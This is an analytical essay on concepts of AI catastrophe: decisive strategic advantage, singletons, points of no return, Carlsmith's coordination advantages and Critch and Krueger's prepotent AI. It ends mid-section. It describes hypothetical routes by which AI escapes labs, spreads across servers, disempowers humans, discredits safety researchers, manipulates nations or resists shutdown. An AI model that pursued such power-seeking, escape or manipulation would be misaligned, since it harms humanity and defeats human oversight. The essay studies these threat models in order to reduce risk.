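# Alternatives to decisive strategic advantage as the pivotal concept in AI risk

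## What decisive strategic advantage means and what it leaves out

In the study of catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI), a decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might follow if people built a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than the best human minds in almost every field. Many later arguments about AI risk depend on whether an AI system could gain a large enough lead to take over.

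Some authors have since asked when it becomes too late to change course, whether or not any AI holds power by then. Others have described AI that no group of humans could stop (prepotent AI), the permanent loss of human influence, or the share of control that humans retain. Lawmakers and officials tend to write about "loss of control". All these ideas compete with decisive strategic advantage, which has a fairly exact meaning and a specific role in the argument about AI risk.

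### The lead and the singleton

Bostrom says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A government that could conquer the world but chose not to would still qualify, because the definition concerns what the holder could do. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes this definition and applies the term to a state superpower that owns a sufficiently powerful AI, so the holder does not have to be a machine.

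How large a lead an actor needs depends on the world it is trying to dominate. The EA Forum's topic entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps even safety from every existing and future attack. An AI that destroyed civilisation and perished with it would therefore never have held a decisive strategic advantage, though almost everyone would call the result a catastrophe.

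Even the best historical candidates are hard to classify. In 2014 the AI researcher Katja Grace ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), readers applied the definition to the United States of 1945, which alone had atomic bombs. One reader thought it could have dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that the destruction of a few cities would hardly have defeated it. Grace found American domination plausible but thought that any small group inside the bomb project would have struggled to dominate the world.

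For AI, the size of the lead depends heavily on the speed of the "takeoff", the rise of AI from roughly human level to far beyond it. According to Grace's summary of Bostrom, leading technology projects in the past were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If, for illustration, capability doubles every *d* months and the second project trails by *L* months, the leader is always 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable. With a six-month lag, that factor is about 1.4 if capability doubles every year, 64 if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 if it doubles every two weeks.

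Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's post, thought the largest of these factors unlikely. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners gain more by selling them than by hoarding them, and that a small group with a head start still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same reasoning, a project with $100 billion would need a 100-fold jump, which a six-month lead would provide if capability doubled about every four weeks. One reader objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can steal from it or overpower its armies. Christiano replied that theft on that scale requires being better at theft than everyone else, and that a suddenly rich firm would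 more likely have its own assets confiscated. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI progress will jump abruptly, without the rest of the world anticipating it.

Such a lead matters to Bostrom because its holder might use it to form a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can fend off any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligence or even a single moral code that everyone enforced. It can therefore arise by treaty or by a convergence of values, without anyone ever holding a decisive lead. It can also be good, bad or neutral.

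When a state goes wrong today, its rivals may overtake or invade it, and its people may emigrate. Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would face none of these outside checks, and that surveillance and other security technology might make it permanently stable.

### How the argument reaches catastrophe

The classic argument for AI catastrophe combines these ideas with two claims about goals. The orthogonality thesis is that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for many different final goals. The argument runs roughly as follows.

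1. During a fast takeoff one AI system pulls so far ahead of all rivals that it gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The system pursues goals of its own, and by the orthogonality thesis its intelligence does not guarantee that these goals are good for people.
3. By the instrumental convergence thesis, the system has reason to seek power and resources. Humans use some of those resources and might switch the system off, so it also has reason to disempower them.
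4. Because the system would win a contest with humanity, it takes over and forms a singleton.
5. Nobody can dislodge a singleton of this kind, so humanity's loss is permanent.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) treats the moment when an AI first gains a decisive strategic advantage as the first point at which human survival depends on the AI's motives. Until then, an AI with terrible motives cannot carry them out, and people can catch it trying and learn from the attempt. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems' aims match human intentions, therefore has something like a deadline. But Carlsmith does not think it is obvious that any single system will ever gain such an advantage, and he thinks people should work to prevent it.

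AI could also gain dangerous power without the first step. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical arguments by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, lists two routes besides superior intelligence. Software is easy to copy, so a very large population of capable AIs might gain collective power by cooperating. Humans might also hand over power voluntarily because the systems are useful, as when a military gives an AI control of its drones.

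### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The argument is supposed to end in an existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines existential risks as those that threaten either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord shortens this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a definition reproduced in *Are existential risks just about humanity*. The philosopher Hilary Greaves judges the two definitions essentially equivalent in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). Under either definition, an existential catastrophe can occur even if humanity survives. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, counts an unrecoverable dystopia alongside extinction and the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation.

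Neither definition mentions a dominant power, and some of Bostrom's own examples have none. Bostrom describes, under the heading "ephemeral realization", a technologically mature civilisation that starts well, splinters into competing factions and then degenerates. War between major powers could cause the catastrophe, as could economic competition within a large population of machine intelligences. In these examples the catastrophe happens partly because no singleton forms. So even in Bostrom's account, decisive strategic advantage is only one route to existential catastrophe.

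"Permanent" and "potential" both need careful definition. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing and that will otherwise last until humanity dies out. The best possible future is still open to them, so if "potential" meant the best possible future, the dictatorship would have destroyed none of it. Greaves thinks it should still count as an existential catastrophe, because it moves most of the probability from good futures to bad ones. She therefore favours reading lost potential as a loss of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

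Greaves considers a definition based on objective chances, under which an existential catastrophe occurs between two times if the expected value of humanity's future falls by a large fraction between them. She leans towards a version based on the available evidence instead. Under either version, an event can be a catastrophe before its worst effects arrive.

### Four assumptions, and where they fail

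Anyone who uses decisive strategic advantage as the test of whether AI could cause a catastrophe makes four assumptions. The first is that a single holder has the power. The second is that the holder is an agent that uses the power to pursue its aims. The third is that there is a threshold, so that at any time a system either could take over or could not. The fourth is that the danger begins when some system crosses that threshold.

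A soft takeoff is a rise of AI from roughly human level to far beyond it that takes years or decades and gives no project a sudden lead. Under a soft takeoff, decisive strategic advantage has no sharp threshold. If AI systems take on more of the economy and the armed forces each year, their chance of winning a contest with humans might go from negligible to 10%, then to 40%, without a particular month in which they became able to win. Dating the danger from the moment of dominance is also a mistake, since the choices that settle the outcome (which systems to build, what to let them run) may have been made years earlier. The assumption of a single holder is only weakened. A six-month lead gives little advantage when capability doubles once a year, although Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project might still end up dominant.

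In a multipolar scenario, many AI systems, firms or states hold power and none dominates, so by definition none has a decisive strategic advantage. Takeoff speed does not determine whether this happens, since a soft takeoff could end with one winner and a fast one could lift several projects together. A multipolar scenario also undermines the assumption that the outcome reflects some agent's aims, because competition can produce an outcome that none of the competitors wanted. Grace argues that all the copies of one AI program could together outclass the rest of humanity's efforts and still have no strategic advantage, because different people would control different copies. She thinks this is what usually happens with a new technology.

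Carlsmith fixes part of the concept by no longer requiring a single agent to hold the advantage. He calls the original version a "unilateral" advantage and adds three others: coordination, short-term correlation and long-term correlation. A set of AI agents has a coordination advantage if they could take over together and are able to organise themselves to do it. They have a correlation advantage if all of them seeking power in problematic ways would cause humans to lose it, even without any agreement among the agents. The short-term and long-term versions differ in the period over which the agents seek power. For example, one agent might escape from a laboratory and spread across servers in one country, and another might do the same elsewhere months later, neither knowing of the other.

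Carlsmith thinks a coordination advantage is harder to avoid than a unilateral one, because the natural defence against one powerful AI is to deploy others. If people need agents B, C and D to keep agent A in check, the four together may be able to overpower everyone. This isn't guaranteed, because the agents may have no unmonitored way to conspire.

These variants cover many multipolar scenarios that the original concept leaves out, but they keep the threshold, and each still requires AI agents to seek power in recognisably wrong ways. None of the four seems to cover a world in which AI systems obey the law, do what their owners ask and gradually leave humans with nothing to decide.

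A multipolar scenario is also not necessarily a catastrophe. *The polarity problem draft* compares a world with one superintelligence, which has a 10% chance of being aligned, with a world of many superintelligences, of which 10% are aligned. Humanity's chance of safety is about 10% in the first world but may be higher in the second, because the aligned systems could speak for human interests and people might keep some influence as part of a coalition, much as small states do in international relations. How well the analogy with small states holds depends on how much the other 90% need allies.

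### Five test cases

Five imagined cases show where decisive strategic advantage gives a clear answer and where other concepts might do better.

- *Conquest.* A single AI system, pursuing its own aims, seizes control of the world within weeks. No human group can dislodge it afterwards.
- *Late warning.* No AI holds power yet, but rival developers will soon deploy systems that nobody knows how to align. The people who see the danger have no way left to dissuade them.
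- *Automated economy.* Competing firms and states, all of them run by AI systems, steer events between them. People keep legal title to their property and live well.
- *Settlement.* AI systems hold 99% of all resources for good. Humans flourish on the remaining 1%.
- *Contained incident.* AI agents act outside their authorisation for several days. Their operators then stop them.

Conquest fits the definition of decisive strategic advantage in every respect, because a single actor with its own aims crosses the threshold and the danger begins at that point. The definition clearly covers none of the other cases.

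In Late warning, nobody holds a decisive strategic advantage, and perhaps nobody ever will, if the rival systems together ruin the world. Yet much of the loss may already have happened. If the chance of a good future was 80% before the developers committed themselves and is 10% now, and every other future is no better than extinction, then seven eighths of the expected value is gone. On the chance-based definition that Greaves considers, this would probably already be an existential catastrophe, even though every AI system is still under its owner's control.

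The automated economy case has no dominant party either. The AI systems might have a coordination advantage in Carlsmith's sense if they could combine against people, but the case does not depend on their doing so. The people in it are comfortable and own things, so any problem with it must concern who controls the economy's direction. Someone who sees no problem can point to the same comfort, and the definition of decisive strategic advantage does not help decide which view is right.

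In Settlement, the AI systems may well have a decisive strategic advantage if they form one bloc, and be using it gently. But knowing who could dominate whom is not enough to tell whether the result is a catastrophe, because that also depends on how much value the future contains. Bostrom counts a future as a flawed realisation of humanity's potential if it achieves only a small part of the value that was possible and nobody can put it right. Settlement fits that description if the 99% goes to worthless purposes, but not if the AI systems are sentient and use their share to live well. Greaves allows that replacing humans with another kind of intelligent, sentient being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view.

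Contained incident is clearly not a case of decisive strategic advantage, because an AI that its operators can stop within days has not dominated anything. This exclusion counts in the concept's favour, since a concept that classed such an incident as a catastrophe would be too broad to be of much use. But the concept also excludes Late warning and Automated economy, where far more is at stake.

Anyone who proposes a replacement therefore has to decide which of the last four cases count and explain why. No AI is in charge in either Late warning or Contained incident, so the difference between them must be something like whether people can still change the outcome. People live well in both Automated economy and Settlement, so a verdict on either depends on whether human influence matters for its own sake, how much of it people need, and whether they could get it back. Widening the definition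 until all four count is easy, but it is harder to include Late warning, and perhaps Automated economy, on grounds that still exclude Contained incident.

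## The point of no return: when it becomes too late to change course

Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that people who plan their careers around AI risk should focus on the point of no return, the day when the people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. Career planners often ask instead when AI might take over, since work that helps only after that date comes too late. But the point of no return could come years before any AI commands an army or governs a country.

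### Three ways to be too late

In one of Kokotajlo's three examples, a laboratory has built a superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. The laboratory still keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned system could oppose theirs. The AIs might need years to conquer the world, but it would already be too late for anyone to prevent it.

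In another example, much weaker, narrow AI systems spread through the economy and begin to drive a slow takeoff. Their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for making them safe. They are also so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow progress or keep AI out of positions of power. People who see the danger wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

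In the last example, AI is good at little except persuasion. Factions with plenty of money and data use persuasion tools so effectively that every question becomes tribal, and governments and AI projects stop listening to arguments about risk. Kokotajlo adds that the community of people worried about AI might fall apart, or get worse at working out what is true.

None of these examples requires an AI that already holds a decisive strategic advantage, but some are more convincing than others. In the AGI example, the laboratory faces a deadline set by other developers' plans. The other two examples are less convincing because they depend on political opposition or public confusion lasting, and either might fade.

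Kokotajlo builds on a remark Toby Ord made in the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Ord was explaining his estimate of a one in six chance that humanity fails to get through this century with its potential intact. The estimate includes cases where the damage has become unavoidable but has not yet happened, as it might with climate change. For an asteroid, the critical moment would be the last time people could launch a deflection programme or begin storing enough food. By Ord's definition, the existential catastrophe happens at that moment, because humanity has lost its potential even though nobody has died yet.

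Ord's asteroid example involves more than one deadline. While researching his book, Ord learned that the known deflection methods do not work on asteroids big enough to threaten an existential catastrophe, because an asteroid ten times as wide has a thousand times the mass. Someone would first have to invent a new method, so the last chance to deflect such an asteroid could pass before astronomers had found it. The last chance to store food might come years later.

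### Why growth figures may give no warning

Forecasters often use economic growth to date the arrival of powerful AI. On one common definition, AI is "transformative" once it makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Paul Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo replies that an "AI-induced point of no return" could easily come before growth speeds up at all.

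One reason is that new AI capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run cannot replace workers across the economy, but it could be the power behind a political faction. Another reason is that faster growth takes time, because companies must design products, build factories and displace established competitors. Kokotajlo thinks political and military takeovers can be quicker, and notes that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years.

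An unaligned AI might not need a takeover to make it too late to change course. In 2020, Kokotajlo described the opposition to such an AI as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers, whom it would only have to discredit. If the AI was unaligned because its developers had used a flawed safety method, it could support the many respected people who already believed the method worked. Humans could do something similar with AI that has no goals of its own. For example, a company that dismissed AI risk might use its latest systems to win the public argument.

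The obvious objection is that AI has many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a disaster, so some growth should come first. Kokotajlo answers that faster growth would require AI to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that those tasks might well include enough to bring about at least one point of no return. This shows only that a point of no return could come before faster growth. He calls the arguments inconclusive and says the point could also come years after growth accelerates. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that it would probably come first.

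Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. World output was still on roughly its ancient trend, and growth did not really pick up until about 1850. Kokotajlo thinks that by 1700 the rest of the world could do little to stop Western dominance, though he warns against relying on the analogy. Whether it was too late also depends on the period considered, since most of the colonies eventually won independence.

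If Kokotajlo is right about the order of events, people should judge a takeoff by the period before the point of no return. He calls this the crucial period, and asks whether it contains smaller failures that people can learn from, whether many projects share in the progress, and whether the public takes the risk seriously. These are harder to measure than world output. Kokotajlo accepts the loss of precision, and thinks the market value of the leading AI projects would be a better proxy than world output.

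### How much can people still change?

Kokotajlo's essay describes the point of no return sometimes as the loss of the ability to reduce AI risk and sometimes as the date when people have much less influence over the future than they used to. These are different, because a group could lose most of its influence over the future and still be able to talk one laboratory out of releasing a dangerous system. The definition based on risk is easier to make precise.

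Let *p*(*t*) be the probability of catastrophe, judged at time *t*, if a particular group makes no further effort. Let *q*(*t*) be the probability if the group takes the best action still open to it. The largest cut in risk that the group can still achieve is then

*R*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) − *q*(*t*).

For a chosen level *r*, the point of no return is the earliest time from which *R*(*t*) stays below *r* for good.

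Suppose that *R* is 30 percentage points in the first year, then 18, 9, 4 and finally 1 in the fifth year, and that it never rises again. The date of the point of no return depends on which level of *R* we choose as the threshold.

| Smallest cut in risk that counts as significant | Point of no return |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | Year 2 |
| 10 percentage points | Year 3 |
| 5 percentage points | Year 4 |
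| 2 percentage points | Year 5 |
| 0.5 percentage points | Not within the five years |

Which of these dates is right depends on how large a reduction in risk counts as significant, and the figures don't determine that. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, reducing its probability by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, which most people would call significant. By that standard, it is not too late even in the fifth year. But a government deciding whether to stake its entire foreign policy on the problem might reasonably want a larger effect.

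The choice of level matters less when *R* falls quickly. If *R* dropped from 30 points to 1 within a month, every level in between would put the point of no return in that month. During a soft takeoff, *R* may decline over decades, and two people who agree on all the facts but choose different levels could put the point of no return many years apart. The concept applies to slow developments, which decisive strategic advantage handles badly, but it is least precise there.

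"The best action still open" must also be limited to actions that the group has a realistic chance of finding and carrying out. Otherwise *R* would be meaningless, because, as one commenter on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* points out, in the loosest sense of "could" it is never too late, since somebody could always type out the code of a friendly AI.

*R* also doesn't have to fall every year, because people learn and gather resources. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. More time lets people who work on AI risk recruit, raise money and improve their understanding. But it also lets governments and others deal with more of the problem, which leaves less risk for anyone else to remove.

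### Too late for whom, and for what

The phrase "too late" conflates three questions: who has lost the ability to act, how likely a catastrophe now is, and whether the outcome people can no longer change is a bad one.

*R* always belongs to some group. Ord's remark is about humanity, whereas Kokotajlo writes about "we AI risk reducers", who are few and not very powerful. It could be too late for them while a head of government could still order a halt to a dangerous project. The dates can differ even among people who share an aim. Forethought suggests that researchers and policy experts who can start work immediately may have the most effect if AI arrives soon, but that funders may have more if it arrives later, because large sums take time to spend well.

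Catastrophe can be likely or unlikely when *R* is low. If *R* is 1 point, the group's best effort may reduce the risk from 90% to 89%, or from 2% to 1%. The risk may also be 50%, with the result depending on technical facts that nobody can now alter. A point of no return is bad news only if *p*(*t*) is high when *R*(*t*) becomes low.

The value of humanity's future need not drop at that moment either. Suppose an asteroid will destroy civilisation unless it is deflected, and nobody was ever going to launch the mission. When the last launch date passes, humanity loses the option to deflect it, so on Ord's account the catastrophe happens then. But the expected value of the future was already close to zero, because nobody was going to use that option. If lost potential means lost expected value, as Greaves prefers, the catastrophe happened earlier, perhaps when the mission lost its last political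 support.

A good outcome can also be locked in. Suppose every developer adopts a reliable method of aligning AI, and institutions make that method almost impossible to abandon. The remaining risk is tiny, so nobody can reduce it by much, and the world has passed a point of no return by almost any threshold. The same would be true of a benign, permanent singleton of the kind Bostrom describes. Nobody would call either outcome a catastrophe just because it was too late to change course.

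People might still be able to improve mediocre outcomes after they have lost the power to affect the risk of takeover. Forethought counts these two kinds of influence separately. The value of reducing takeover risk is the reduction multiplied by the value of a future without takeover, and the value of improving such a future is the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens. Suppose this chance is 60% and a future without takeover is worth 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Cutting the risk by one percentage point then adds 0.5, while raising the value of the future without takeover from 50 to 60 adds 6. People who could do only a little about takeover might therefore still have a lot of useful work to do, such as stopping the world from committing too early to a hastily chosen set of values.

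In a later edit to his essay, Kokotajlo also distinguished points of no return caused by AI from those with other causes. Forecasts about AI should concern only the first kind, but someone deciding whether to spend years at graduate school should also consider nuclear war and pandemics, which could just as easily make the plan worthless.

### Whether there is a point to find

A critic in the discussion of *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* accepts that people must act before a disaster, but denies that the point of no return is a fact about the world. The critic imagines a one-kilogram ball in free fall and asks when it becomes too late to stop it from hitting the ground. The answer depends on how strong the available net is. Ignoring air resistance, a net that can absorb 49 kilogram-metres per second of momentum can stop the ball for the first five seconds of its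 fall, and a net twice as strong can stop it for the first ten. It would therefore be odd to use the point of no return to decide which net to buy.

Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that he had defined the point relative to a "we" with a certain amount of influence. The critic still objected that real influence is so tangled that there is probably no identifiable point. On this view, humanity lost a little of its chance when OpenAI was founded, a little when the mathematician Norbert Wiener failed to drop everything to work on the alignment problem in 1960, and a little when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Observers could date an AI's seizure of power, but where they place the point of no return depends on which alternative histories they compare.

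Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, so opportunities that disappeared long ago do not count. This handles the ancient Greeks example, but it makes the date depend on when someone starts counting. In the example above, a group that starts in the first year with 30 points has lost more than half of them by the third, while a group that starts in the third year with 9 points does not lose half until the fourth. The critic seems to be right that *R* is the underlying quantity and that any single date summarizes it. But even a rough summary may be enough to choose between a plan that produces results next year and one that takes ten years.

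Another objection is that political will can return. A hard point of no return comes when AI systems are powerful enough to prevent people from switching them off. A soft one comes earlier, when people could still switch the systems off but will not, because the economy, the armed forces or even their personal relationships depend on them. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on releasing GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers because so many people liked it.

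But if people merely do not want to switch the systems off, they might change their minds. Mass unemployment could bring an anti-AI government to power, or the leader of a nuclear state could decide that the race had to stop and threaten the others into negotiating. Suppose that *R* falls from 30 to 18, 9 and 4, then climbs back to 12 after an election. With a threshold of 10 points, the third year would have been wrongly identified as a point of no return. A soft point has to involve something more durable than people's current lack of interest in switching the systems off. For instance, AI companies might have captured the institutions that could regulate them, or a country might no longer be able to feed itself without the systems. Even then, it is hard to be sure that a political situation is permanent.

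People may also recognise the point of no return only afterwards, if at all. Nobody can calculate how governments will respond to a warning about AI in three years' time the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path. Kokotajlo allows that the loss of control may be gradual and may have begun years ago.

A planner can account for the point of no return without knowing when it will come. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it will come within five years, and that work done after it achieves nothing. To be the better choice, a plan that produces results in five years then has to achieve at least 1.43 times as much (1 divided by 0.7) as one that produces results now. Such estimates are rough, but people make them whenever they work to an unknown deadline.

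People will start too late if they think the point of no return is further away than it is, and they may give up if they wrongly decide that it has already passed. If enough people give up, it will become too late to change course.

### Late warning and the automated economy

Late warning resembles Kokotajlo's example of the confined AGI. If the risk is 90% and the people who see the danger can barely change that probability, *R* is close to zero for them, even though no AI holds power yet.

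For the rival developers, *R* is still large. If abandoning their plans would bring the risk back down to 20%, *R* is 70 percentage points. Humanity therefore has a way out until the systems are deployed, in the sense that some humans could take it. Whether this counts as "still open" depends on how likely the developers are to change their minds, so the concept gives a clear answer only for the people who raised the alarm.

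Contained incident correctly gets a different result, because the operators regain control within days and *R* hardly falls. *R* may even rise if the incident frightens governments into acting.

The automated economy is a harder case because the definition of *R* assumes that everyone knows which outcomes are catastrophes. Kokotajlo's example of narrow AIs spreading through the economy is one way such an economy could arise, and a soft point of no return might come long before AI systems ran every firm and state. Later writers call this kind of slow loss of control gradual disempowerment. If a comfortable life without control over events is acceptable, the automated economy may carry little risk, and *R* is low because there is little to reduce. If losing control is itself the catastrophe, it has already happened in this scenario, and the question is whether people could get control back.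 The point of no return can date the loss of that ability, but someone first has to decide whether losing it would be a catastrophe for people who are otherwise living well.

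## Prepotent AI: transformative and unstoppable technology

Different groups reach their points of no return at different times. The AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger avoid this complication by asking what all of humanity could do. Their 2020 paper, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, surveys 29 lines of technical research that might lower the risk of human extinction. They call AI "prepotent" if, roughly, it would change the Earth enormously and humanity could not stop it.

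### The definition

An AI system or technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that meets two conditions.

- *At least as impactful as humanity.* The change must be at least as significant as everything people have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- *Unstoppable to humanity.* No collective of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if every member suddenly agreed that it should end.

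A transformation can still count as unstoppable if people can alter it but not stop it. For example, if machines were covering the continents with factories and people persuaded them to leave one continent alone, the transformation would still be unstoppable.

The second condition covers every possible collective, but only the largest one matters, because everybody acting together can do whatever a smaller group can do. An AI is therefore unstoppable in this sense exactly when all of humanity, in full agreement, could not stop it.

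Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units. The units may cooperate or compete, and rival companies may have built them. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch adds that all the world's self-driving cars can be thought of as a single system with many builders. A prepotent system therefore needs no leader or common plan. Decisive strategic advantage requires a dominant holder, and Carlsmith's variants of it require AI agents that seek power. Prepotence requires neither, so a multipolar economy could be prepotent even if no machine in it sought power.

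Critch and Krueger avoid starting from superintelligence because an AI could endanger humanity without surpassing people in almost every field. Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable uses the instrumental convergence thesis, which seems to assume that the AI behaves roughly like a rational agent choosing means to its ends. That assumption may not hold for thousands of narrow systems that affect the world only in combination. Critch also avoids this starting point because he does not want people to put off work on extinction risk until superintelligence arrives.

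### Three ways to become unstoppable

Critch and Krueger describe three capabilities that might make an AI prepotent without making it superintelligent.

- *Technological autonomy.* The AI outperforms the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals. It could build other prepotent systems, or expand its own industry until people were as helpless against it as wild animals are against ours. Critch imagines factories that do their own research, build more factories and eventually defend themselves with nuclear weapons.
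- *Replication speed.* The AI copies itself and uses up physical resources faster than civilisation can respond. A virus can kill a far more intelligent animal in this way, because it only has to overwhelm the immune system. Critch finds this less plausible than technological autonomy.
- *Social acumen.* The AI manipulates nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually.

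Social acumen fits the definition least well. In Critch's example, a persuasive AI wins public office and brokers deals between countries that make it hard for anyone to oppose its plans. Whenever people organise against it, it divides them with threats and offers, so no coalition lasts long enough to stop it, even though everybody wants it to stop.

However, the definition supposes that everybody agrees, which could mean two things. If people all want to stop the AI but must still organise despite its threats and offers, it may well be unstoppable. If they can also act together, they might remove it from office, so the AI would be prepotent only if it had some further defence, such as control of the armed forces.

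### Nested categories and deployment events

Prepotent AI is a subset of what the funder Open Philanthropy calls transformative AI, which roughly corresponds to the first condition alone. Critch illustrates the difference with robots that sell very cheap solar panels door to door. The robots might end the need for fossil fuels and change relations between states, but people could stop them by agreeing not to answer the door.

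Some prepotent AI is also unsurvivable, meaning that deploying it would create conditions in which the human species cannot survive. Critch and Krueger call this misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI. Because people's values conflict, it is unclear what an AI aligned with all of humanity would do, so they define misalignment by an outcome almost everyone wants to avoid, human extinction.

They place "extinctive" AI between prepotent and unsurvivable AI. It leads to human extinction, even though people could have prevented that outcome at every point. Nobody can stop a prepotent system, but people may still be able to alter the transformation it causes. For example, people might be unable to halt the growth of a machine economy but able to keep its waste out of the air they breathe, and still fail to do so.

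A similar case falls outside the scheme. Suppose people could have switched the machines off altogether at any time before the last human died, but never did. The machines would have led humanity to extinction without ever being prepotent. Critch and Krueger say little about such voluntary extinctions, partly because they expect most prepotent AI to be unsurvivable.

They also distinguish three deployment events. Each can happen either when someone deploys a system of the relevant kind or when a system already in use becomes one.

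| Deployment event | What humanity can still do |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Perhaps stop or reverse the transformation |
| Prepotent AI | Perhaps channel the transformation, but not stop or reverse it |
| Unsurvivable AI | Nothing that would prevent extinction |

Since each category contains the next, the events can only happen in this order, though they may coincide. The last event is a point of no return for the whole species, but extinction itself may come much later. If an AI technology becomes unsurvivable in 2085, humanity can no longer avoid extinction, but people may still be alive after that year. Smaller groups may reach their own points of no return many years earlier.

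A system can cross one of these lines without its developers changing it. In one example from ARCHES, one group runs a powerful system that manages machine-learning projects but lacks a key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm, the system learns to use it, and the combination is prepotent although neither group set out to build a prepotent AI. A system can also cross a line because people become weaker. A war might destroy so many resources that humanity could no longer survive an AI it would have coped with before.

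### From prepotence to extinction

Critch and Krueger think prepotent AI would probably be unsurvivable unless people took great care. Their reasoning, which they call the human fragility argument, goes roughly like this.

1. Humans can live only within narrow physical limits. They need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and tolerable temperatures, air pressure and radiation. Machines already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars.
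2. A prepotent AI would, by definition, change the Earth on a global scale, and people could not stop the change.
3. Most of the states in which the Earth could end up would be fatal to humans.
4. Unless someone works to make the AI safe, nothing steers its effects towards the states that humans can survive.
5. Deploying a prepotent AI without any safety effort would therefore probably lead to extinction.

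They add that more and better-coordinated effort would reduce the risk, but that it is hard to say by how much without a rigorous theory of human safety.

Extinction can be likely even if each route to it is unlikely. Suppose humans need ten conditions to survive, and an AI has a 10% chance of eventually violating each one, independently of the others. The chance that it violates at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If careful design cut each chance to 1%, the combined chance would fall to about 10%.

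The definition doesn't guarantee changes big enough for the third premise. People can survive an impact as great as humanity's, since humanity has already had that impact and now numbers eight billion. Critch and Krueger worry that the changes would compound over time, and that machines, unlike people, could keep operating after the air became unbreathable. The argument therefore requires the transformation to continue well beyond the minimum for prepotence.

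The fourth premise is more doubtful. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrarily generated prepotent AI to an arbitrarily generated planet, which humans would almost certainly be unable to live on. But people choose which AI systems to build, and those systems start work on a planet that is already habitable. Even a company concerned only with profit would reject many of the conceivable designs that poison the atmosphere, because they would kill its customers. Critch and Krueger partly accept this. They say the probability of survival depends on which prepotent systems people are likely to produce, and therefore on how much coordinated effort goes into safety. They do not try to estimate that probability.

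Other arguments about AI risk rely on a similar count of possible goals. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differing opinions on AI risk, groups 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity. One step is the claim that most possible goals have no place for humans. Developers do not choose goals at random either, although training could produce a goal that nobody chose. In both cases, knowing that most possibilities are bad is not much help in judging the risk without some idea of how likely each one is.

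The planet comparison is more convincing when an AI system no longer depends on people. Machines that trade only with other machines have no commercial reason to keep the air breathable. Even a system that began with good intentions would have to indefinitely preserve the conditions people need to live, and nobody could stop it if it went wrong.

ARCHES cites two bodies of research on how well people manage hazardous technology. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" implies that complex, tightly coupled systems fail catastrophically by default. Other researchers have studied organisations that have run dangerous systems very reliably for decades, including nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and air traffic control. But decades are short compared with a permanent transformation. If a prepotent AI had a 1% chance of fatal failure in each decade, humanity would have only about a 37% chance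 of surviving a thousand years.

### When everyone could stop it but nobody does

The unanimity condition takes disagreement out of the test. If people can stop a transformation only by agreeing to do so, the chance that they stop it is

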